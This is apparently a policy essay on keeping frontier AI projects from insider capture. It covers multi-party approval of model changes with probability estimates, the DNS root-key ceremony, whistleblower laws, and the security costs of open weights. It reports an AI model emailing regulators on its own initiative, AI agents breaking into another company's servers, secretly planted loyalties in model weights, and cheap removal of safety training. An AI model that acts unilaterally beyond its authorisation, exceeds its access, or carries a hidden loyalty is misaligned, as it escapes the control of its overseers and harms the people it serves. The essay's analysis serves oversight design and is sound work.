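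Outsiders can check that the project follows the rule if it publishes every approval in an append-only log. Each entry would give the hash of the change, the date, the reason and the signatures, and anyone with the approvers' public keys could count the valid signatures. A customer's software could send questions only to servers whose attested weights appear in the log. Apple's devices apply a similar check to server software.

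The log gives no evidence of unlogged changes. Attestation can catch an unlogged change to the model in use, and a replay check can catch one made during training, but neither covers machines outside the system.

### The arithmetic of capture

Suppose each of five approvers has a 10% chance of joining a faction or giving in to it, independently of the others. A three-of-five rule fails if at least three of them do so, and the chance of that is

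10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%.

With one approver it would be 10%. A higher threshold is safer still, but it makes legitimate changes easier to block. The last column of the table assumes that every approver is honest but has a 10% chance of being unavailable.

| Rule | A faction gets its change approved | An honest change has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
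| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five to approve also gives each of them a veto, so a faction that controls a single approver could keep a captured model in service by refusing to approve its replacement.

These figures are only as good as the assumption that the approvers are independent. Suppose one executive appoints all five. The executive has a 10% chance of leading a faction, and in that case all five go along. Otherwise each still has their own 10% chance of being captured. The rule now fails with probability

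0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.108, or 10.8%.

Five approvers are now slightly worse than one independent approver. If the executive appoints only one of the five, the figure is 1.3%. It is 3.5% with two appointees and rises to 10.8% with three, because three can approve anything without the others. The power to dismiss approvers is nearly as dangerous as the power to appoint them, since an executive can keep dismissing people until three agree.

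Even independent approvers can conspire, and five people with control of a very powerful model might be tempted to. One solution is to require two separate majorities, for example two of three insiders and two of three outsiders. If the executive controls all the insiders, and each outsider has an independent 10% chance of being captured, this rule fails about 0.35% of the time.

### The internet's root key

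Since 2010, outsiders have helped guard the root key of the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. A computer can check that an answer is genuine by following a chain of digital signatures that begins with this single key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can erase the key if someone tries to open them.

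Each site has seven outside key holders, called crypto officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) bars anyone from serving at both sites. It also excludes people affiliated with ICANN, with the ICANN affiliate that operates the key, or with Verisign, which publishes the root zone. The 14 officers listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 13 countries, and only one is from the United States.

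The officers do not hold pieces of the root key. Each has a key to a safe-deposit box that contains a credential for the signing device, and the box opens only if a member of staff turns a second key. The boxes are in one safe and the signing device is in another, and different people know the two combinations. A signing needs three officers and at least six other people. It goes roughly like this:

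1. Staff write a script for the ceremony. They also confirm the hash of Verisign's request with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call.
2. Everyone meets in a room that nobody may occupy alone. The officers check the seals and serial numbers on the bags that hold the equipment.
3. Staff switch on the signing device with the credentials of three officers. They check the request again, either by having someone from Verisign read out its hash or by verifying its link to the previous request.
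4. The device signs the keys that Verisign will use in the next quarter. Staff export the signatures, switch the device off and seal everything in new bags.

ICANN streams the ceremony live and publishes the records. For the 30 April 2026 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides the proposed script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three cameras, the logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash. Anyone can follow the script while watching the video. Seven other outsiders hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups, and recovering that key requires five of them.

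The system was disrupted twice in early 2020. First, a newly fitted lock failed and staff had to have a safe drilled open (APNIC, *Drilling for the KSK*, 2020). Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Staff considered asking three of them to send in their keys, or drilling open their boxes. On a public mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. According to an account published by Kühne, four officers handed their credentials to staff, who acted in their place. At the ceremony on 23 April, staff signed keys for nine months rather than three so that they would not have to meet again soon (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020).

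The arrangement is very useful against insider capture, mainly because it makes it very difficult for ICANN's staff to use the key secretly. Doing so would require several staff to cooperate and would probably leave drilled locks, broken seals or missing footage. Outsiders do not make it physically impossible for staff to use the key, since staff carry out the signing even in normal times and the rules let them force open an officer's box if the officer's key is unavailable.

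Another weakness of the arrangement is that ICANN itself chose the first officers, according to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010). Both sites are also in the United States. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by a key holder, raises the concern that the American government could keep officers from entering, and the question of whether ICANN should open a site in another country, perhaps near its offices in Geneva or Singapore.

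### From four signings a year to thousands of updates a day

ICANN normally needs the root key four times a year, so it can hold a ceremony for each use. Open-1B's training run updated the model's weights about 2,700 times a day, which is too often to hold a ceremony for each update. Approvers could not sign the weights in advance either because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, weights in training change too often to have a stable reference hash.

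The Domain Name System has a similar problem. Its records change much more often than every three months, so the root key signs other keys, which sign the records. An AI project could copy this by having its approvers sign a plan for the run, covering the starting weights, the code, the data, the filters and the permitted settings. Software would record each update made under the plan, and verifiers could replay a sample of them. The approvers would return at the end to sign the hash of the finished model, and before then only if someone wanted to depart from the plan. For reinforcement learning, they would sign the tasks and the scoring rules.

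People at a frontier company also make many changes by hand. If they made 200 a day and three approvers spent ten minutes on each, review would take 100 hours of work a day. The project would need a lighter rule for routine changes, such as approval by one colleague, and could reserve the outside approvers for changes that affect whom the model obeys, who can use it without safeguards, or which model customers get.

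A faction would try to pass its change off as routine, so outside approvers should decide which changes count as routine and review a random sample of them. As with replayed training steps, a small sample is likely to catch repeated mislabelling but likely to miss a single case.

A full ceremony makes the most sense for the release of a major model, because releases are infrequent, the file no longer changes, and a delay of a day or two is acceptable. Outside key holders could compare the file's hash with the one in the auditors' report, confirm that the required tests took place, and sign on camera without seeing the weights.

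### What the companies do now

The approval rules that frontier companies describe in public are much weaker than this. Anthropic has published some of the most detail about its rules. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 Protections* listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. According to the company's February 2026 risk report, a second employee has to approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources.

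This control is mostly meant to prevent theft. A thief who steals one employee's password still needs another employee to approve the request. The control is less useful against a faction that already has two members. The risk of collusion also grows with the number of people allowed to approve requests. If a plotter could choose among 20 colleagues, each with an independent 10% chance of cooperating, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would cooperate. The plotter would still have to find that person without alerting the others.

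Anthropic acknowledges this limit in the same report, which excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard is meant to cover because defending against them would take more investment than the company has made so far. The report defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This group must include many of the people best placed to alter a model. The standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but Anthropic's May 2025 policy update widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

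Anthropic has since set a more ambitious goal. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy now recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. This recommendation is not evidence that any company has done so. xAI promised in 2025 that employees would no longer be able to change Grok's prompt without review, but the reviewers would also be xAI employees.

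No frontier company is publicly known to have given an outsider a key without which it cannot train or release a model.

### Emergencies

Companies sometimes have to act within minutes, for instance when a model starts helping users attack a hospital. If three approvers are asleep, someone will want an override, which a faction can also use.

The project can avoid most of this problem by requiring fewer approvals to stop a model than to change it. It could let one engineer shut a model down or return to an earlier version that the approvers have already signed, but still require the full number of approvals to put a new version into service. The approvers should be able to cancel old signatures, though, or a faction could use a supposed emergency to bring back a version with a known weakness.

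Some emergencies will need a new version at once, so the rule could allow an override that expires automatically after a day, alerts every approver and appears in the public log immediately. Outsiders can then count the overrides. Two a year are probably for emergencies, but a company that uses two a week has in effect abandoned the approval rule.

### Approvers who do not understand the change

Requiring approval gives little protection if the approvers cannot tell a good change from a bad one. This is a serious problem with training data, because some poisoned datasets look harmless even to well-informed reviewers. Approvers can check who made a change, whether it went through the normal tests and whether the description matches the file, but they may still approve, in good faith, a change that gives the model a secret loyalty.

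As with repeated audits, adding approvers helps only if they review changes independently. If each has a 20% chance of noticing a harmful change and one objection is enough to stop it, three independent approvers will all miss it 51% of the time. Three who rely on the same summary will miss it 80% of the time, the same as a single approver. Outside approvers probably need their own technical staff and the right to refuse a change solely because it hasn't been properly explained.

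Approvers also need enough time, which is becoming scarce as AI produces more work to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how AI agents are taking over first the work of AI research, then the review of that work, and eventually the decisions. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic. The company's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people therefore read about 0.0001% of the agents' activity, or less, and warn that human reviewers will have to choose between rubber-stamping AI work and handing the review to more AI.

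### AI systems as approvers

AI reviewers have the advantage of being able to read everything, but five copies of one model are not five independent approvers. If the model is secretly loyal to the chief executive, all five copies will probably approve a change that makes its successor loyal too, and the log will contain five valid signatures. The failure rate is then the chance that this one model is captured, however many copies sign.

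Models from different developers would be better, as in Banerjee's cross-checks, but they may still miss the same things because they learned from similar data. A sensible compromise is to let AI systems reject changes or refer them to people, but not give final approval to important changes. Forethought also recommends training the AI systems that do research to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around security. This would partly restore the engineers' power to refuse, as long as nobody has already tampered with those systems.

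Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but that companies may soon begin to delegate these to AI too. One reason is speed, as Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that removes a human approval step may therefore gain far more than the few minutes the approver spent reading, especially if its rivals have already removed theirs.

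Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their security measures would reduce productivity, and they want research into less disruptive versions. They say that separating the teams that work on different data filters can also backfire. It keeps most insiders from learning how the entire system works, but it may produce worse filters, and it leaves only a few people who understand the whole system.

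### Who appoints the approvers

An approval rule inside a company depends on the board, which can change it, and therefore on whoever elects the board. Anthropic has an unusual structure, which Fortune describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, based on the company's 26 October 2026 filing to go public. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

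This protects better against a captured chief executive than letting a company's founders elect the entire board. If the board chose the approvers, a faction of executives would need help from directors they did not appoint. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so outsiders should find out exactly whose consent an amendment requires. If the founders and a few friendly shareholders could amend it, the trust would do little to stop a faction of founders.

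The trustees also have to use their power. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not. The trustees may have had good reasons. Still, trustees who learn about the company mainly from its managers will have trouble recognising a plot among those managers.

A board can also have the legal right to remove a chief executive but lack the support to make the decision last. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. Anthropic's trustees might face the same difficulty with a popular founder.

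A board that meets a few times a year is also too slow to supervise changes to a model, because an administrator can replace a file in seconds. The trust or the board could instead appoint two or three outside approvers with fixed terms, their own technical advice and their own signing keys. Executives could not dismiss them or release a major model without their approval. The structure that Fortune describes does not give the trust such a key.

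### Projects run by several companies or states

Some people want to merge frontier development into one project, under one government or several. Forethought advises against this unless centralisation is needed to reduce other risks, and wants any such project to be designed from the start to resist a coup. Approval by several parties would be more important in a merged project than in a single company, because the project would have no rival of similar strength to check its models.

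In a project run by five states, each could hold a key, and any three keys might be needed to approve a new training run, a release or access to a model without safeguards. The states would have different interests and separate intelligence services, so they could be much more independent than five employees of one company. But three close allies might always vote together, and the rule would then give the other two little protection. Requiring approval from both groups would solve this, though it would also let either group block the project.

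AI companies could approve one another's releases. They know enough to understand the changes, and each has a strong reason to expose a rival that insiders have captured. But each also has a reason to delay a rival's best product and learn its secrets, so they would need strict deadlines for objections and independent reviewers to examine the confidential material on their behalf.

The host country is harder to constrain. If all the computers are in one state, its government can send in soldiers, keep the other members' representatives out and run the models without the approval software. Encrypting the stored weights and dividing the key among the members would not protect a copy that is already running. The other members would be safer if they had enough chips at home to run the same model, because the host would then at least not have sole access to it.

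## Whistleblower channels

A faction that gets around an approval rule may still need other people to prepare its data, run its computers or ignore what they have seen. Any of them could tell someone outside the project. A whistleblower channel gives them someone to report to who can act, and some protection against punishment for reporting.

A true whistleblower report can expose capture directly. Silence is weaker evidence that a project has not been captured, because it counts only if people who knew about a capture would have been able and willing to speak.

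### The chance that somebody speaks

Suppose n people know about a capture, and each of them reports it in time with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

| People who know | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 83% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

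This example assumes that clean projects never produce a report and that each person who knows of a capture independently has a 10% chance (q) of reporting it. An observer starts with a 5% probability of capture and hears no reports. If fifty people would have known about a capture, this silence lowers the observer's estimate to about 0.03%. If five would have known, the estimate falls only to 3%, and if one, to 4.5%.

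Only people who understand what is going on count towards n. An engineer who loads a dataset with a harmless description has taken part in the capture but knows of nothing to report. A faction can therefore keep n low by dividing the work into pieces that look innocent.

Automating research reduces the number of people who could report a plot much further. Suppose a plot involves five conspirators and 45 colleagues who cannot avoid noticing it. Each conspirator has only a 1% chance of reporting it, because they chose one another carefully, while each colleague has a 10% chance. The chance of exposure is about 99%. If AI agents take over the colleagues' work, only the conspirators know, and the chance falls to about 5%. Some bystanders will remain, such as data centre technicians, but they see the machines and electricity bills, not what somebody has trained a model to do.

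### Why the formula is too optimistic

People in one company have the same managers and lawyers, hold options on the same stock, and see what happens to colleagues who complain, so their decisions to report are not independent. Suppose that in half of all companies nobody would ever report, and that in the other half each person would report with a probability of 20%. The average probability of reporting is still 10%, but fifty people who know now give only a 50% chance of exposure, because in half of the companies all fifty stay silent. Silence then lowers the observer's estimate of the probability of capture only from 5% to about 2.6%, and another thousand witnesses would barely lower it further.

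Volkswagen's emissions fraud suggests that wrongdoing can stay hidden even when many insiders are involved. New York's attorney general alleged in 2016 that dozens of employees had been involved. If thirty people each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a fraud, it would be exposed 96% of the time. But the company sold the rigged cars in America for about six years, and outside researchers prompted the investigation by measuring exhaust on the road.

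Shared circumstances can also help, but only if someone speaks first. Others in the same position may then be more willing to confirm the allegation, which brings it closer to proof.

### Evidence from other industries

Organisations discover fraud by their own staff most often through tips. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases for its 2024 report and found that 43% were detected through a tip, compared with 14% through internal audit and 3% through external audit. Slightly more than half of the tips came from employees. The typical fraud had lasted a year before it was detected, which would be too late if a faction needed only a few months to capture the project.

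These figures describe frauds that somebody caught, so they don't show what share of all frauds a tip would expose. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that only about a third of frauds at large American companies are detected. In an earlier study of 216 alleged frauds at such companies, they found that employees revealed 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the securities regulator (7%).

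In 82% of the cases in that study where the name of the employee who spoke up was known, the employee was fired, resigned under pressure, or had their duties significantly changed as a result. These were large public scandals, and an employee who reports a padded expense claim probably faces less retaliation. Surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that 44% of Americans who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation in 2017, and 79% in 2020. These figures depend on what each employee regards as retaliation, but even the lower one would make a sensible person hesitate before reporting.

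Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered, and this applies to much of healthcare. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 14% in other industries. It would be harder to reward someone for exposing a secret loyalty, because there may be no stolen money to share. A regulator or a common industry fund would have to pay the reward.

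### The dismissals at OpenAI

AI companies have also made people reluctant to speak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

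A dispute in the autumn of 2026 is harder to judge. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

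On 8 October the three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They give a separate account for each person:

- Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing them for an investigation without precedent. He has said elsewhere that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.
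- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking material about a new model design to *The Information*, a technology news site.

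OpenAI disputes this version. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, but it did not connect the dismissals with METR or give specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

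Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because both the researchers and OpenAI have reputations to protect and the company has not published its investigation's findings. An employer may have good reasons not to discuss former staff in public, but a company removing people who knew too much could give the same reasons. None of the three researchers has alleged insider capture.

The dismissals matter for the exposure model even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak and the other dismissed researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and do not know what they are allowed to say. If a case like this lowered q, each witness's chance of reporting a capture, from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one of five witnesses would report it would fall from 41% to 23%. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but OpenAI announced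 new work with METR in November.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for frontier AI companies. A 2019 EU directive protects whistleblowers generally, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would add federal protection but is still a bill.

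| | California's SB 53 | EU directive with the AI Act | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and managers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which concerns | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers to the public, and lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI |
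| Who can receive them | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who can act | The company, national authorities and EU bodies, or the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company who can act |
| A secret loyalty that breaks no other law | Only if it poses a catastrophic risk or violates the company's published safety framework | Perhaps | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

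SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of a few listed causes, such as a model that helps make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. A model that secretly serves the chief executive might cause none of these harms, and it would still be under the control of the person who runs the company.

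California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe in it how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes by insiders. An employee who sees someone secretly alter the weights may therefore be able to report a breach of SB 53 itself. But an executive could claim to have authorised the change, and SB 53 might not protect an ordinary data engineer who found it. A more general California law protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal.

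SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, but a company need not show a report to an officer accused in it. This exception helps only if the people running the channel do not answer to that officer.

The European directive covers far more people. It also lets them go public if they have good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public, or to think the authorities would retaliate or do nothing. Since November 2025 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, has run an encrypted reporting tool. People can report in any official EU language, stay anonymous and exchange further messages with the office.

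In Europe, the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models determine whether a secret loyalty would qualify. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity, and a hidden loyalty could well breach those duties. The case is weaker for a model that a company uses only internally and never puts on the European market. The Act does not cover projects that serve only military or national security purposes. An engineer in San Francisco can report to Brussels, but European law will do little to stop a Californian employer from firing them.

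The federal bill would best suit reports of insider capture because it covers any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is not illegal. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief, and Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* stresses that they would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. A whistleblower who won would get their job back, double back pay and damages, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

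The bill's separate security clause covers lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI, but not those that could let someone alter it. So a person who discovered that one employee could change the weights without being noticed would have to argue that this was already a substantial and specific danger. Adding "or altered" to the clause would fix this.

Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and neither version had passed by late August. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress does not appear to have passed the whistleblower provisions since.

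A separate law covers federal employees and uses the same standard of danger, but it excludes the intelligence agencies. Someone on a secret government AI project might be able to report only to an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees. None of these American laws lists an outside evaluator such as METR as a recipient of reports, so an engineer who reports a suspicion to an evaluator relies on the company's permission.

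### A channel that outsiders could trust

Whistleblower reports should go to someone the suspects cannot fire, such as a regulator or an office that a legislature appoints. The recipient also needs staff who understand model training, because a lawyer who hears that someone added 900 unusual examples to a fine-tuning run may not see why it matters.

The recipient must also be able to check a claim without publishing it. This could work as follows:

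1. The person reports the date of a change, the hash of a dataset or the number of a log entry. They don't have to carry any files out of the building, which limits leaks.
2. The recipient collects the records directly from the company's servers and compares them with outside copies of the append-only log.
3. If the report names a principal, auditors test the model for that loyalty, using the copy of the weights that an independent custodian holds.
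4. The recipient tells the person what it found and publishes the outcome in general terms.

An insider's suspicion and an auditor's tools are each weak alone, but even a vague tip can make an audit far more powerful, because auditors search much better once they know the principal's name. Testing 25 names in 1,000 situations would take five million conversations. A witness who knew both the name and the situation that triggers the loyalty would cut that to 200.

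Whistleblowers are hard to keep anonymous. Encryption can hide who sent a message, but if only five people knew about the plot, the faction has only five suspects. Automation reduces the number of suspects further, because a plot then needs fewer people. The recipient can protect its source by inspecting every project on an irregular schedule, so that a visit doesn't reveal that someone has reported a concern.

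Insiders may also stay silent because nobody wants to be the only accuser. An information escrow, which the law professor Ian Ayres and co-author Cait Unkovic proposed in 2012, holds a report sealed until a second person makes a matching one. Suppose this raised each witness's willingness to report from 10% to 30%. With five witnesses, the chance of a report being delivered would rise from 41% to 47%, even though delivery would take two reports instead of one. With only two witnesses, it would fall from 19% to 9%. Escrow therefore suits larger groups, and people should be able to choose immediate delivery instead.

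Published counts help outsiders judge whether staff use the channel. NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines, finds that a typical organisation receives about 1.6 reports a year for every 100 employees, on all subjects. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would receive about 80, and if it received none, the most likely explanation would be that staff distrusted the channel. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised, aggregated information about reports every year from 2027. A small company's figures may need to be combined with other companies' figures, or a faction inside the company could work out that someone had reported it.

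The number of reports a channel receives cannot show whether staff would report a plot by the chief executive. Outsiders could learn more from anonymous surveys of staff about whom they would tell and what they would expect to happen. They could also send the channel realistic dummy reports and publish how long it took to respond.

### False reports

Some reports will be wrong. An employee may misread an innocent experiment, hold a grudge or work for a rival. A faction could also flood the channel with nonsense, or accuse an honest approver to have them removed.

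Suppose the probability that a project is captured is 5%, and that 41% of captured projects and 10% of clean ones would produce an allegation of capture. An allegation then raises the probability to about 18%. That easily justifies an investigation, but not shutting down a project or dismissing an executive. If the accuser gives a detail that only a witness could know, and the recipient confirms it in the logs, the probability should rise much further.

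The channel's rules should not penalize honest mistakes, because that would also silence people who are right but unsure. The European directive strikes a sensible balance by protecting anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true and requiring penalties for those who knowingly report falsehoods. People accused in a report also need a chance to respond before the recipient publishes their names.

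### Reports from AI systems

If AI agents replace the human witnesses, perhaps the agents could report capture themselves. They read far more of a project's records than any employee does, and they don't depend on a salary.

In a test that Anthropic disclosed in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 found evidence of faked drug-trial results at a fictional company and emailed American regulators on its own initiative. Researchers had given the model access to email and told it to act boldly. Many people found this alarming, since a model can misunderstand what it reads and a user can feed it invented evidence.

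Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. For now, it tells Claude to rule out unauthorised reports because Anthropic thinks the model's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has made no arrangements for such reports. Claude can still object or refuse to help, and the constitution asks it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately.

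In the exposure model, thousands of copies of one AI model count as little more than a single witness, just as they would count as little more than a single approver. If a faction has captured the AI model, none of its copies will report the faction. A faction could also retrain an AI model that would otherwise report it, or block the model's messages.

Even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. If a company's AI agents perform ten million tasks a month and wrongly suspect a plot in one task in 100,000, they will send 100 false reports a month. A recipient with a few staff would soon start ignoring them.

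A narrower arrangement seems more promising, in which the developer openly authorises its AI research agents to report only suspicious changes to a model's training data, weights or access rules, and only to one outside recipient. The recipient would treat each report as a lead and check it against the logs. An attested program would deliver the reports, so that insiders could not filter them without detection. Because the developer had agreed to this in advance, a model that sent a report would be following instructions.

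One advantage of such a channel over any human one is that outsiders could measure q. They could show copies of the model hundreds of staged plots, mixed with innocent experiments, and count how many of the plots they reported. The result would be an upper estimate if the model recognised the tests, and it would apply only to the version tested.

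## What each kind of disclosure costs in security

A whistleblower who gives a regulator the number of a log entry reveals almost nothing that a thief or a rival could use. A company that publishes its weights gives everyone everything the model can do. The other ways of proving that a project is clean fall between these two, and they can have four costs:

- Dangerous capability spreads. People who could never have built the model can use it to break into computer networks or to help make a weapon.
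- The weights become easier to steal, because more people, machines or buildings have some access to them.
- A faction learns how outsiders will check it, and prepares for those checks.
- Trade or state secrets leak, such as a training method or the work that an intelligence agency gives the model.

A company can cancel an evaluator's password in minutes, and auditors can replace tests that have leaked. But the evaluator will still remember any training method they were shown, and nobody can delete leaked weights from every computer that has a copy.

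### Open weights

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues, who wrote it, work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and so has little reason to exaggerate the dangers.

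After a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot see who is using the model, trace misuse or make anyone install a correction. If auditors find a secret loyalty in an open model, the loyalty stays active on every computer whose owner has not installed the replacement, whereas the company can replace a hosted model for every customer at once.

A company that hosts a model can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users, but someone who runs a downloaded copy escapes these controls. The copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but people can remove that training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already retrained thousands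 of open models to disable their safeguards, and technical defences can only make this take more work.

Some users will not need to retrain the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser component. Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model from July 2026, also attempted offensive hacking when testers asked. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the entire attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

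### How officials and companies judge the risk

In 2024 the NTIA, an American government agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government learn to monitor them. Officials now sound more worried. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the release of models with dangerous capabilities as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In July 2026 the institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders therefore have roughly four to seven months to prepare before anyone can use the same skills without safeguards.

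*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* regards the wide spread of open models as inevitable and calls for more resilience to their risks. AI companies disagree with each other about openness, and their positions partly match their commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to their models, favour keeping frontier weights closed. Meta, Hugging Face and Nvidia favour openness, and Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who wants to run an open model.

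*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence that older models are safe, but it is little evidence about models that can attack a small network on their own, because these have been available for only a few months.

Supporters of open release have three main replies. One is that open models also help the people who protect networks, who can run them on their own computers and adapt them without depending on a few suppliers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in two security evaluations, GLM-5.2 was about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. The same skills help attackers, so the net effect on security depends largely on whether defenders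 can repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights addresses the wrong problem, because safeguards can be removed from closed models too. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove safeguards from a closed model with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can screen such jobs, ban the customer or shut down the service, while Z.AI has no such control over anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.2.

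The remaining reply is that rivals will release similar models anyway. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer ones. This is a good argument for releasing a model no stronger than those people can already download. It is much weaker for a frontier model, the kind a faction would find most useful, because publishing one at launch would give attackers its hacking skills four to seven months early, by the UK institute's estimate.

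Publishing the weights of a model that could do serious harm seems a bad way to prove that insiders have not captured the project. Attestation can give customers good evidence of which model is running without making the weights public.

### Evaluators as a way in

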